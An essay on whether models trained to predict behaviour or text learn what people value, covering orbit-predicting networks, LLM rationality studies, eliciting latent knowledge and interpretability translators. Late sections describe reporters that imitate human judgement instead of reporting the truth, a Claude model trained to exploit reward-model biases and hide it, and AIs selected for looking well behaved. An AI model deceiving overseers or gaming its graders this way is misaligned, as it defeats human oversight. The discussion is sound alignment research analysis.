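Nobody knows the true mechanism behind the choices in Psych-101, so it is hard to tell whether Centaur has learned it. The mechanism behind planetary orbits, however, is known. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's force law.

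They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in new systems. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, reasoning that a model with Newton's law already inside it would need few examples. Its forces were poor even for our own solar system. To find out what law the network was following, they ran a program that searches for the formula that best matches a set of numbers. Newton's law is

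*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),

in which distance makes no difference. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the data and the search program were good enough.

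Part of the problem was how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable, and looked for physical quantities inside the networks.

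When a network could use 100 earlier positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could use only the two latest positions, the reverse was true. The networks that could use more positions also predicted better. Liu and colleagues think this is because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

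In this example, greater accuracy favoured Kepler's ellipse over Newton's law of gravity. The ellipse is a reasonable description of an orbit, but it doesn't help predict what would happen if a second star came near. A network had done, in a much simpler subject, what Steiner feared models of people would do.

Restricting the network's memory was enough for it to learn the force, without anyone writing Newton's law into it. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newtonian motion depends on no more than that. Nobody knows the equivalent restriction for people. Limiting a model of a person to the last two moments would exclude the plans and promises most likely to show a smoker's wish to quit.

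Inferring forces from orbits also resembles inferring values from choices in that the data leave a latent variable undetermined. A light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so the size of the force on it can't be calculated from its positions alone. The planet's mass is like the smoker's craving in this respect. Vafa and colleagues addressed the problem by giving the network two true readings of the force from each system in the test, but nobody has even one such reading of what a smoker wants.

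Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a predictor can keep the distinctions that matter for its next prediction and lose others. They trained networks on 20 million games to predict the next move, then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Two boards that allow the same moves now will often allow different moves later, so further play can still expose the error. More records of the smoker's choices, however, would not show whether the smoker likes smoking or craves it.

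### Networks small enough to read

Experiments with tiny networks gave more encouraging results. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks to individual animals and people in six learning tasks, most of which involved choosing between options whose payoffs change. Each unit carries one number from trial to trial. Networks of one to four units predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice more accurately than over 30 classical models did, and about as well as larger networks did.

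Ji-An and colleagues also fitted networks to the choices of simulated players, which followed known, standard learning rules. The networks predicted the choices as well as the rules that had produced them, and the best network had the same number of variables as the true rule. So predictive training can recover a mechanism, at least when the mechanism is simple and the designers keep the network small.

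With a single unit, all that the network carries forward is equivalent to one quantity, the log odds of choosing the first option over the second:

*L* = log(P(first) / P(second)).

The researchers could see the whole strategy on one graph by plotting how *L* changes after each win or loss. In a game where the better of two options switched without warning, a monkey that failed to get a reward moved towards indifference. An ideal reasoner would have treated the failure as evidence for the other option. In a network with two units, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero. No classical model had included this drift, and when Ji-An and colleagues added it to one, that model predicted almost as well as the network.

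Larger networks predicted the animals' choices equally well, but only the small ones could be laid out on a graph and understood. This approach was harder to apply to people. In three human tasks, with 918 to 1,961 participants each, the best networks had 5 to 20 units. Since each person had made only 150 to 200 choices, the researchers first had to train a large network on everyone's choices and then train the small ones to copy its predictions for each person.

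Binz and colleagues arrived at a readable model differently. Participants in one experiment chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data much worse than Centaur did. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and saw that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted slightly better than Centaur. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers find what the first rule had missed, but the final rule came from people and a language model reasoning in ordinary psychological terms.

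Limits can also make a network behave more like people. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* trained networks to perform a task well, without trying to match human responses. Networks without restrictions learned an optimal strategy quite unlike the participants'. The network that best matched people had all the limits that the researchers had inferred from human behaviour, including a processing bottleneck and limited working memory. These restrictions produced the typical human shortfalls.

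### Goals that came with the instructions

In these experiments, selecting for accuracy ruled out models that ignored the task, and in small networks it recovered known rules, but it still left room for large differences between models. Oh and Gobet's eight main models predicted new participants in familiar experiments almost equally well, with scores between 0.509 and 0.537, or typical probabilities of 58% to 60%. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, or 45% down to 36%. The larger models did better there, presumably because of what they had learned from text beforehand. Only three of the 14 models did better on the unfamiliar experiments than a language model with no training on Psych-101.

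None of this tests whether a model has learned what people value. In most of the experiments, the researchers told participants what to aim for. Someone playing a slot machine in a laboratory, for example, is trying to win points, and every model in the comparison could be built on that assumption. The open questions were how people learn, remember and explore, which are all part of the planner.

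Some of the choices in Psych-101 depend on what people want for themselves, such as choices between money now and money later. Centaur can predict how impatient a participant will be, but Psych-101 does not record whether that impatience is a preference or a weakness, and none of Centaur's scores depended on the distinction.

A readable network would have the same problem. A one-unit network fitted to the smoker's choices would again combine preference and craving in a single *L* of 1.39. Its graph might show in detail how that sum rises after a bad day and falls after a cough, but it would have no separate axis for the wish to quit.

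The records in Psych-101 also give limited evidence about what people want. Each participant appears in only one experiment, so the data can't be used to check whether what a model infers about a person in one situation holds in another. Most responses are choices among options set by an experimenter rather than people's own words about what they want.

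## What language models learn about what people want

Unlike the choices used to train Centaur, ordinary text such as novels, letters and online forums is full of people describing what they and others want. A smoker may write that she is dying for a cigarette and, a few lines later, that she wishes she could quit. A model trained to predict text has to predict both sentences, and learning the vocabulary of belief and desire helps it do so, even if some other description of people would better predict their movements.

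In 2019, soon after OpenAI released GPT-2, Steiner pointed out in *Training human models is an unsolved problem* that the language model could answer homework questions even though it was trained only to predict the next word. If someone typed a question about the year Magna Carta was signed and left room for an answer, the most likely continuation was the answer. Perhaps designers could get at a model of human values in the same way, by asking questions, without knowing which neurons represented it. *The artificial intentional stance* ends with a plan to consider whether asking GPT-2 "What does the human want?" and letting it continue could solve AI safety.

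Steiner did not expect this to work in general. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, he imagined an AI that learns from sensory data and from text that people type to it, and asked whether designers could call up the concepts they needed by typing the right words. He thought that, with enough resources, training for accuracy would still lead the AI to describe the world at a lower level than people do, but he left open that this might work in practice.

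Another, simpler problem is that a language model answers a question with the most likely continuation, which is the true answer only if people usually write the truth. Most people who give a date for Magna Carta get it right. But what people write about someone's wants may be polite, flattering or mistaken, and nobody can look up the correct answer.

### Taking people at their word

Statements about wants also seem to be evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves out. Someone who watches television on tired evenings may say, "If I were more rational, I would be exercising." A participant in the debate over Kokotajlo's reply argued that such remarks carry information about the planner and the reward function as well as the policy. This remark contradicts two of the degenerate explanations, that the person is indifferent to everything and that the person wants whatever they do.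 It is consistent with the contrary explanation, that the person wants the opposite of what they do, because that explanation also implies that a tired person would be better off exercising. But the contrary explanation fails when the same person says after a morning run that running was exactly what they wanted.

The participant accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but thought it was the wrong one to prove. It concerns which explanations fit a person's policy, and the participant thought the question should have been which explanations fit everything we observe, including what people tell us about themselves. Physicists have no comparable testimony about how to divide events into laws and initial conditions.

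Armstrong replied that speaking is another action. A listener needs some assumption to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. The theorem applies unchanged to speech, because we can add the remark about exercise to the list of actions and rebuild the degenerate explanations to fit it.

A small calculation shows where the assumption comes in. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that the smoker wants to quit and that she likes smoking, and then hears her tell her sister that she wants to quit. By Bayes' rule,

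new odds = old odds × P(she says it | she wants to quit) / P(she says it | she likes smoking).

If she would say she wants to quit with probability 0.9 when she does and 0.3 when she doesn't, then her saying it raises the odds that she wants to quit from 1:1 to 3:1. If her sister nags her so much that she would say it with probability 0.9 in either case, the odds stay at 1:1. The AI can count how often she says it, but to estimate the two probabilities from her record, it would have to know on which occasions she really wanted to quit.

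Armstrong is right about the logic, but the objection shows that the missing assumption might be short. The assumption that what people say about their wants is usually true excludes all three degenerate explanations, and it is close to Lewis's principle of truthfulness. Stating it is far less work than writing in the intended explanation by hand, which Armstrong expected designers to end up doing.

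The short assumption is least reliable in the difficult cases. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) draws on psychological research suggesting that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In some experiments, people gave convincing reasons for a choice after experimenters secretly switched its outcome. So a smoker can sincerely be wrong about why she smokes. Designers need a rule for when to believe people that covers embarrassment, politeness and self-deception.

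### Where a text predictor could find the rule

Armstrong later came to think that language models had picked up much of this rule from text. In *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, he answers an objection from Stuart Russell, who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had been trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov. But he had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes won anyway because she missed the trick he had left for her. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs context, such as the $700,000 prize in Kasparov's match, and has to know already that people care more about dollars than about Monopoly money.

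He then tried the example on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. He described the same weak queen move twice and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was large, the answer was that he definitely did. When the opponent was a young daughter he was trying to encourage, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong concluded that language models can supply the assumptions his theorem requires. The theorem still holds, because the models learned from text whose writers had already interpreted one another's behaviour, not from a record of behaviour alone.

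This is the most encouraging development for Steiner's old hope since he gave it up, but the GPT-3 test does not test predictive training alone. A reader who repeated it got the same sensible answers from a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, while the original version produced a wide range of creative but unhelpful continuations. The original may well have contained the same knowledge, since a text predictor can reasonably continue a question about Kasparov as a quiz or a short story, but human feedback had helped to select continuations that answer the question.

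Armstrong added the caveat that an AI might write well about human flourishing without meaning what we mean by "human" and "flourishing", and that people themselves have no definition of either that covers every future situation. One reader thought this worry exaggerated, arguing that a model of text is also a model of the world. "Dogs are mammals" appears more often in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. This argument is weaker for what people want, because the frequency of "I want to quit" reflects both what smokers want and what they think they ought to say.

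### Predicting people and interpreting them

A language model can be good at interpreting people but bad at predicting them. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models on both tasks in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025).

To test prediction, they used 9,831 of the choices between gambles that Peterson's group had collected, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They asked each model what a participant would choose, then compared its answers with people's actual choices and with the option that had the highest expected value (the average payout).

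For interpretation, they adapted an experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet, X. Someone who takes a bag containing only X over a bag with two other sweets seems to like X a lot, but taking X when nothing else is offered is very little evidence of liking it. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking.

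The table gives correlations for models that reasoned in writing before answering. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Predicted choices and highest expected value | Predicted choices and people's real choices | Inferences about sweets and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
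| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with the highest expected value, so the models predicted that people would be much more rational than they are. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions about monkeys, its answers became less rational and closer to what humans had done.

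Without written reasoning, the models' choices were less rational but hardly closer to people's. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices was 0.60, and in some cases it seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. The models also got worse at interpreting choices, with GPT-4o's correlation falling from 0.97 to 0.65. They did less well, too, at interpreting choices between electric shocks, where taking one shock to avoid two is little evidence that someone likes it. GPT-4o reached 0.87 on these choices with reasoning.

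The two results fit together because people also assume that others are rational. In the original experiment, a model of an almost perfectly rational chooser matched people's inferences about sweets with a correlation of 0.98. Liu and colleagues suggest that books and articles encourage the assumption, because editing removes mistakes and fallacies. On this account, the models had learned people's theory of people, including its errors. (Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the same gambles, so it is unclear whether the models were worse at this than a human observer would have been. An earlier study found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves.)

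These models are nearly the reverse of the alien but accurate predictor that Steiner feared, since they interpreted people as humans do but predicted them poorly. If the aim is to recover what people mean by wanting, that may be the better failure. It also suggests that accuracy and human interpretation can diverge in practice, since a model trained further on choices like these would have to assume people are less rational to predict them.

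But the sweets were an easy case because nobody in the experiment had a craving, and it was safe to assume that people choose what they like. That assumption fails for a smoker who wants to quit. Her friends know not to apply it to her smoking, but the experiment did not test whether the models make such exceptions.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues' models were more inclined to assume rationality when they reasoned in writing, and written reasoning has since become standard in language models. Economists at HSE University and the University of Lausanne tested somewhat newer models in a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and in a common version, whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on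 down to zero. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) explains that researchers use such games to measure how many steps of this reasoning a player takes.

A good player has to estimate how far the others will reason. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart", because they expected more logic from their opponents than people show. These opponents ranged from first-year students to experienced scientists.

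Other recent studies look at what models choose for themselves. This is weaker evidence of what they have learned about people, because a rational model could in principle predict an irrational person's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering maximise their expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models choose between gambles more rationally than conversational models do.

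Some evidence points away from rationality. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave language models a large set of experiments designed to reveal human biases. As the models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, while in tasks about beliefs the advanced models often answered rationally. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) shows that these advanced models were of the same generation as Liu's. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that how closely models followed prospect theory varied greatly by setting, with sport and military decisions differing from economic and career decisions. It attributes this to patterns in the way people talk about each subject. If that is right, models can learn human attitudes to risk from language without being trained on recorded gambles.

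Even when a model chooses as people do, it may get there differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, to choose between ordinary and premium versions of a hundred products. Their example is jam. Write *q* for quality and *p* for price, with 1 for the fancy jar and 0 for the standard one. A shopper takes the fancy jar when

α_Q(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > α_P(*p*₁ − *p*₀),

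where α_Q and α_P are the weights the shopper puts on quality and price. According to one theory of human choice, calling the purchase a treat makes people see the jam as a luxury, so they pay more attention to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues added such cues to the questions, and the average model became more than twice as likely to choose the premium product as it was with a practical cue. They then varied prices and quality separately for the ten models whose numerical preferences they could measure. In only 26% of the combinations of model and cue did the weights on both quality and price shift as the theory predicts. In 12%, both shifted the wrong way.

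If the theory is right about people, these models made humanlike choices without the steps that lead people to them. Models also differ in how closely they resemble people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a game in which players race to develop AI and can take unsafe shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like people's, depended most on the opponent's previous move, while two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk.

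### Wants and feelings inside the network

A network's answers may not reveal everything it represents, and Wang notes that its written reasoning may or may not be what it used to reach its answer. Researchers have therefore looked for values in the network's internal activity.

An early test, *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, measured how well language models could predict widely shared judgements about justice, wellbeing, duties, virtues and everyday morality, and found their ability promising but incomplete. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) studied the long lists of numbers that language models use internally to represent text. The researchers took the single direction along which these lists varied most and used a text's position on it as a score for how good the situation was for the person in it. In some models, this score worked about as well as BERT,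 an older language model, trained specifically for the task. The researchers needed labelled examples only to find out which end of the direction meant greater wellbeing.

That last step recalls the reversed explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A single direction can order situations from worst to best, but the direction alone doesn't show which end is good. One reliable label is enough to determine that. This suggests that a language model may make the sign problem very easy to solve, although people still have to provide the label.

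The same thing happens in an experiment on whether human-like concepts make values easier to learn. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagined a robot that steals candy and is scolded. If it groups actions as people do, it should also become less likely to steal a wallet. They collected people's ratings of short descriptions of 50 actions, and asked people and several language models how similar the actions were. Each artificial learner was given one set of these similarities, which it could not change. It then repeatedly chose from ten of the actions and received a rating for each choice. Learners with more human-like similarities learned faster, took fewer actions that people rated as bad, and did better on actions they had not met before. This held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

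Their simulations make the reason easier to see. In an earlier version of the paper, Wynn and colleagues (2023) gave 50 imaginary actions random moral scores from −3 to 3 and calculated the similarity of actions *i* and *j* as

6 − |*m_i* − *m_j*|,

where *m* is the score. They then spoiled the similarities to varying degrees. For one type of learner, the correlation between the quality of its similarities and the number of immoral actions it took was −0.80. This result is partly built in, because the researchers had calculated the similarities from the scores. A learner with perfect similarities already had the moral distance between any two actions. It lacked the direction, since reversing the sign of every score leaves every similarity the same, and it got that from the ratings.

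With real language models, the similarities come from text, so the result is less automatic. It fits Wentworth's view that sharing people's concepts greatly narrows the search for their values. But the learners were scored on how well they matched people's ratings, whether those ratings reflected what people value or what they thought they should approve of.

A model may contain a direction that tracks wellbeing without using it, so researchers have to change the internal activity and check whether the model's behavior changes. *Sparks of Rationality* tried this with emotions and compared it with writing the emotion into the prompt. Prompts shifted the models' choices strongly, while changing the internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects. But those effects were more human-like. For example, the models became more averse to risk in a way that still depended on the expected payoff.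 So a model can contain a representation of feeling that influences its choices somewhat as feelings influence people's. The study tested only the models' own choices, however. A similar test for value learning would change the model's representation of a smoker's wish to quit and check whether its prediction of what she will do changes.

### From one value to another

The tests so far all start from something a person did, said or rated. Inferring one value from another, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of the flu shot, is a separate ability. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. A music service can predict tastes from statistics about similar listeners, but statistics are little help in predicting preferences about technologies or disasters that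 nobody has experienced yet.

He proposes a formula for such inferences. The value of an outcome *o* to a person is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ_*i* Impact(*o*, *x_i*).

Here *r*(*o*) is what *o* is worth to the person for its own sake. Impact is how much *o* changes the expected value of a further outcome *x_i*, according to the person's beliefs. If failing to get *x* is worth zero, the impact is *V*(*x*) times the change in the probability of *x*.

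Suppose a smoker values healthy lungs at 100 and thinks quitting would raise her chance of keeping them from 0.7 to 0.9. The impact of quitting is 20. If the effort of quitting is worth −5 to her, quitting has a value of 15, even if she has never tried it or mentioned it. If she wrongly believes smoking is harmless, the impact is zero and the value is −5. An AI that used the formula could work out what she wants now and how that would change if she learned the facts. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't represent her reasons for wanting something, so it might infer from her buying nicotine patches that she finds patches rewarding.

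Text should be good training for this, since people often give one want as the reason for another. But the models' success with the bags of sweets doesn't show that a model can do it, because there they inferred preferences from choices. The formula also has to start from what the person values for its own sake. If the AI counts her craving as part of *r*, it will carry that mistake over to everything connected with smoking.

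### Separating talk about values from values

A language model that did well at all of this would certainly contain a model of how people talk about values, and it might contain a model of the values themselves. Wang warns that a weaker system could produce the same results by forecasting what someone will choose and then adding a plausible reason. He asks anyone who claims that a model does more than this to state what its explanation is supposed to track, and to find evidence that the weaker system could not have produced.

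In the smoker's case, the evidence could come from two women who both smoke on 80% of occasions and both tell their families that they want to quit. One likes smoking and says it to keep the peace, so that *d* is 1.39 and *b* is zero. The other has a *d* of −2 and a craving of 3.39. Now both start a treatment that removes cravings. The first woman still smokes on 80% of occasions. The second smokes on

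1 / (1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.12,

or 12% of them. Before the treatment begins, researchers could give the language model the rest of what they know about the two women. Perhaps one mentions quitting only when her sister is in the room, while the other looks up clinics at night and tells nobody. A model of talk would expect the women to go on saying the same things and would have little basis for expecting different results. A model of their wants should forecast the difference. Researchers could then alter its representation of the second woman's wish to quit, and check that its forecast of her smoking changes along with its forecast of her words.

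This test still depends on people agreeing that the treatment removes a craving and doesn't change what the woman wants. Armstrong would call that a normative assumption, though most smokers who ask for such a treatment would presumably share it.

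## From a model that contains human values to one that uses them

If a language model correctly forecasts that a treatment for cravings will help one of the two smokers and not the other, it contains something that tracks what each woman wants. A clinic could use the forecast to decide whom to treat, and a tobacco company could use it to decide which customers need a discount to stop them leaving. Predictive training does not teach the model to favour the clinic's use over the company's.

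Steiner's old hope is useful only if the model contains information about what people want, designers can extract it reliably, and an AI's choices depend on it. Language models partly meet the first condition. Extracting the information and getting an AI to act on it usually take further training, and someone has to decide what that training rewards.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that people can't see for themselves. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos they would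 rate highly.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond on its pedestal, and another might let a thief take it while the camera shows a fake picture. If the videos look the same, people will rate them equally highly. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could hardly predict what the camera will show next.

So the designers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people can't tell.

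A reporter could do well in this training by being a direct translator, which finds how the predictor represents the diamond's position and converts that into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. But a reporter could do equally well by being a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would say.

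| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief tapes a photograph over the lens, badly | A photograph with a visible edge | No | No |
| The thief hacks the camera without leaving a trace | The diamond | No | Yes |

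People can label every case here except the undetectable hack, and the two reporters agree on all the cases people can label. Training for accuracy therefore can't separate them. If some labels are wrong, this training favours the simulator. For example, if people misjudge 20 cases out of 10,000, a perfect simulator repeats the mistakes and matches every label, while a perfect translator is marked wrong on all 20.

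The vault example shows that a problem like Steiner's can arise even if the predictor represents everything the designers hoped for, because accuracy may not distinguish an honest report of what the predictor represents from a good imitation of human opinion.

Wants are also harder to ask about than diamonds. Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept to questions about the outside world that have clear answers. Both smokers tell their families that they want to quit, so a human simulator with only the families' information would report that both want to. Training the reporter on people whose words and actions agree would not distinguish a reporter that repeats what an observer would conclude from one that reads out what the predictor represents, because both do equally well on those people.

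The predictor might not represent individual wants in a convenient form either. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through society, without referring to anyone's beliefs or preferences. It should still predict well what individuals say. Its model could in principle be translated into human terms, but learning that translation might be much harder than learning to imitate human answers.

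### A penalty for complicated reporters

Christiano and colleagues consider one remedy that penalises complexity, a form of regularisation. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters match them perfectly, so the penalty favours the simpler one. This seems likely to be the translator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary that gives the predictor's equivalent of each human concept. The simulator needs a whole human model, including how the concepts relate to each other and how people draw conclusions from what they see.

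The counterexample is a predictor that is much more complicated than the human model. The simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, while the translator's also depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor works with solid objects, the translator might need only a short dictionary entry for "a person in the room". The entry could get progressively longer for predictors that work with molecules, atoms and fields. The human model stays the same size, so the simulator may eventually become the simpler reporter.

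Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that the physical world can't get more complicated for ever. They reject a strategy once they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, because they want one that will keep working however capable AI becomes. So the counterexample doesn't show that the penalty would fail on a real network. If networks learn much the same abstractions as people, as Wentworth expects, the dictionary may be short enough for the penalty to work. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising the time a reporter takes to answer, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to do its own inference.

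Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a contest for other remedies. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describe a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. The proposal uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answers about both. But a reporter could give different answers without giving true ones, so sensitivity alone isn't enough.

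### Translating a network's activity into English

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have built a translator that doesn't need people to label its answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together, both made from copies of the language model they want to study. One takes the long list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at a particular word, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other has to rebuild the numbers from the description. They measure success by

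1 − (error of the rebuilt numbers) / (error from always guessing the average).

A score of 0 means the description is no help, and a score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect. The translators started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score depends on the numbers, not on anyone's opinion of the description, so the main training doesn't directly reward a translator for imitating human judgement. But the translators first learned to write readable descriptions by copying summaries from another Claude model, which had read the original text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Some descriptions may therefore be plausible guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a translator could infer things the activity doesn't contain.

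The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. For example, one description of the model's activity on a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Researchers can check such claims against the passage, but they have no comparable way to check a description of what the model believes.

One way round this is to study a model whose beliefs researchers planted. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude on documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI investigator using the translator could find the cause of the model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data. This is encouraging, but the result depended on which layer of the network the researchers studied. When they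 trained translators on a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not the scoring system behind them.

Researchers also used the translator to find a mistaken model of a person. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translator's descriptions suggested that, well before it began to reply, the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. They could read the model's representation of the user, and it seems to have affected what the model did, but it was false.

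Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026, translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, while a complete account of its mechanisms remained difficult. Such tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in its everyday operations, although the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey says the need for these tools is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes.

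### Learning values from bad data

Even a perfect translation of a model's representation of human values wouldn't make an AI act on those values. The second half of Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes how an AI might come to act on them without anyone locating them inside the model.

He starts with a model that has learned a simple representation of human values from prediction alone. Designers then train a second learner on data about what people want, such as ratings of possible outcomes, and give it access to the first model. The ratings are only a proxy for values, because they also reflect what the raters notice, misunderstand or find flattering. With enough good data, the learner would do best by modelling the raters, errors included. But if the data are noisy, it may not be able to work out the details of the rating process. It might then use the first model's concept of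 human values, which is already available and fits the data fairly well.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose it takes 20 bits of information to point the learner to the values concept and 220 bits to describe how the raters really produce their ratings. Each rating provides 0.2 bits of evidence for the values concept over random guessing, and a further 0.05 bits for the full account of the raters over the values concept. A learner that weighs evidence against complexity will adopt the values concept after

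20 / 0.2 = 100 ratings,

and switch to the account of the raters after

(220 − 20) / 0.05 = 4,000 ratings.

Between those two points, the model uses human values to predict the ratings. If the ratings were noisier, each would provide less evidence, so the model would need more of them to reach either point.

Wentworth warned that this window might not exist. If the first model also has a convenient concept of what raters approve of, pointing to that concept might take only 24 bits. The approval concept would then overtake the values concept after (24 − 20) / 0.05 = 80 ratings, before the learner had enough evidence to adopt either. This seems a serious possibility for language models, because people write so much about how to please examiners, bosses and judges.

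He put the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20%, assuming the first model has a simple representation of human values. He thought most of the objectives people use in training were too far from human values to work, and that a learner would need only a little data to tell the two apart. But people might try many objectives and keep the AIs that seemed to do roughly what they wanted. He worried most that this would select AIs for looking well behaved, whether or not they were. The vault example has the same problem, except that people there choose between videos instead of whole AIs.

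Wentworth thought that if the route worked, the result would be close to ideal, because the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values and could help design successors without magnifying its errors. But nobody would know for sure whether it had worked.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett started a long debate by citing GPT-4 as evidence that part of the alignment problem was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had thought. They had often illustrated how hard it is to specify human values with stories about machines that cause a disaster by fulfilling a request literally. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as sensibly as most people. He claimed that designers now had something close to a usable specification of human values, because they could ask the model, but he didn't claim that this made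 AI safe.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people want, but doubted that it would care. They had been worried about getting human values into an AI's preferences, which they saw as a different problem from getting them into its predictions.

This distinction is right, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, who had accepted that an AI might understand values without pursuing them. A model that judges outcomes well would be useful even if it had no preferences, since designers could use it to score another AI's plans. The greater difficulty is that the other AI would search for plans with high scores, and might find some that only look good to the judge, as the AI in the vault does. GPT-4's sensible answers about ordinary situations are weak evidence that it would accurately score plans another AI had selected for their high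 scores.

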